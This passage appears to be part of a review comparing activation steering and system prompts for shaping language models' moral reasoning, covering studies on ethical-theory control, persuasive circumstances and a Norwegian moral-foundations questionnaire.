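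This objection weakens the claim that Yuan and colleagues control ethical reasoning, but it does not refute their results. Xu and Sun took their directions from written instructions, whereas Yuan and colleagues took theirs from the model with the switch in each position. This difference matters because when Yuan and colleagues used directions from written instructions in their own method, Llama still named utilitarianism about half the time at a requested weight of 0%. They also edited far more of the model than Xu and Sun did. Llama 2 7B has shared heads in 25 of its 32 layers, so "localised" is a loose description of the edit.

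The two studies also measure different things. Xu and Sun score how well an answer applies each theory, while Yuan and colleagues mostly score which theory it names. Using Xu and Sun's scoring on answers from Yuan and colleagues' method would settle much of the disagreement. Until then, the safest reading is that the method precisely controls which theory an answer names, but how much it controls the model's reasoning is uncertain.

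### Steering against a system prompt

Sauter and Schirmer compared steering with a system prompt as ways to change how much a persuasive circumstance sways Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The prompt told the model either to emphasise the circumstance or to ignore it. At an alpha of 5, steering increased the model's sensitivity more than the prompt did for all three circumstances (spelled-out benefits, vivid suffering and family ties). At −5, steering lowered sensitivity more than the prompt did for suffering and family ties, but the prompt lowered it more for benefits.

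The aim of muting is to bring the shift to zero, so a larger reduction is not necessarily better. At −5, steering pushed the shift for vivid suffering past zero.

Steering's main advantage here is that the operator can choose an alpha that lands near zero. A prompt offers no such control, and Sauter and Schirmer note that it is hard to find wording that works reliably across dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues' results support this, since writing exact percentages into the prompt did not give them a usable scale. But Sauter and Schirmer tested only one model, and different wording or a larger alpha could change which method has the greater effect.

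### The Norwegian questionnaire

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tested both methods against the same unsteered models. They gave six open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters a 30-item questionnaire about the five moral foundations and compared the answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians.

Three of the models failed two items designed to catch inattentive respondents. Their average scores looked close to human ones only because they gave similar answers regardless of the question. The other three models were Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

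Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance to measure similarity to the Norwegian average. A difference counts as large if people rarely differ that much, and the measure accounts for which scores tend to rise together. A distance of zero means a perfect match.

Their prompt described an ordinary Norwegian adult who takes part in surveys, lives in a Nordic welfare society and has moderate moral views typical of the country. It contained no survey results. The prompt reduced the distance from 3.65 to 2.05 in Gemma, from 6.26 to 2.37 in Qwen3-14B and from 11.59 to 2.69 in Qwen3-8B. It did not fix the three inattentive models, and Andersen and Dichas did not check it against a second sample of Norwegians.

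For steering, they built each vector from a single pair of sentences, as Turner and colleagues had done, and added it at layer 15 with an alpha of 5. The results for Gemma with a vector for loyalty against betrayal were:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
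| Vector added | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Vector subtracted | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |

Adding the loyalty vector raised the authority score even more than the loyalty score. Subtracting it raised the loyalty score by one point instead of lowering it, so much of the effect looks like general disturbance. Subtraction also brought Gemma's scores closer to the Norwegian average than the prompt did, at least on this measure, but mainly by making the five scores more alike. A short distance therefore does not prove that steering has reproduced Norwegian moral views.

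The Qwen models did worse. The loyalty vector made their five scores almost identical. The vectors for the individualizing and binding foundations pushed Qwen3-14B's scores close to the minimum and raised its distance from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4, respectively.

Andersen and Dichas compared crude steering with a reasonable prompt. They used one pair of sentences and one layer for all the models, and they chose alpha on NorMistral-7B, one of the models that failed the attention check. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of scenarios and selected a layer for each model, and they obtained regular changes in questionnaire scores. The Norwegian study therefore shows that it is much easier to write a prompt that works than to build a vector that works, but it does not show that prompts outperform well-built vectors.

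### Which method suits which purpose?

An operator who wants a model to apply a named ethical theory, or to answer as a certain kind of person, should start with a system prompt. It takes little effort to write, keeps the text fluent and needs no access to the model's internals. Prompting also did better in the April 2026 study, where Llama scored 93 for honesty with an honest system prompt and 77 with the best steering method. The comparison is uneven because the steering had to overcome a malicious prompt, but it gives no reason to replace a good prompt with a steering vector.

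Steering is better than a prompt for partial effects, such as making a model somewhat less responsive to emotional appeals. The operator needs to measure the response on the kind of dilemma the model will face, because the same alpha can have a different effect on other kinds. For a blend of ethical theories, Yuan and colleagues' method gives the best control so far, provided the operator checks the reasons as well as the labels.

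A vector is also clearly useful when the prompt or the model's training causes the problem. If a company hosts a model and lets its customers write the system prompts, a customer could override the company's written instruction to be honest but could not remove a vector that the company adds while the model runs. Mirror steering is the most promising choice here because it limited repetition and did little harm to knowledge, although its effect on honesty was weaker.

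Long conversations are harder because instructions can lose their effect and fixed vectors can degrade the text. The simplest first remedy is to repeat the instruction in each message. If that fails, the operator can test selective steering in conversations at least as long as a typical one, measuring repetition as well as moral behaviour.
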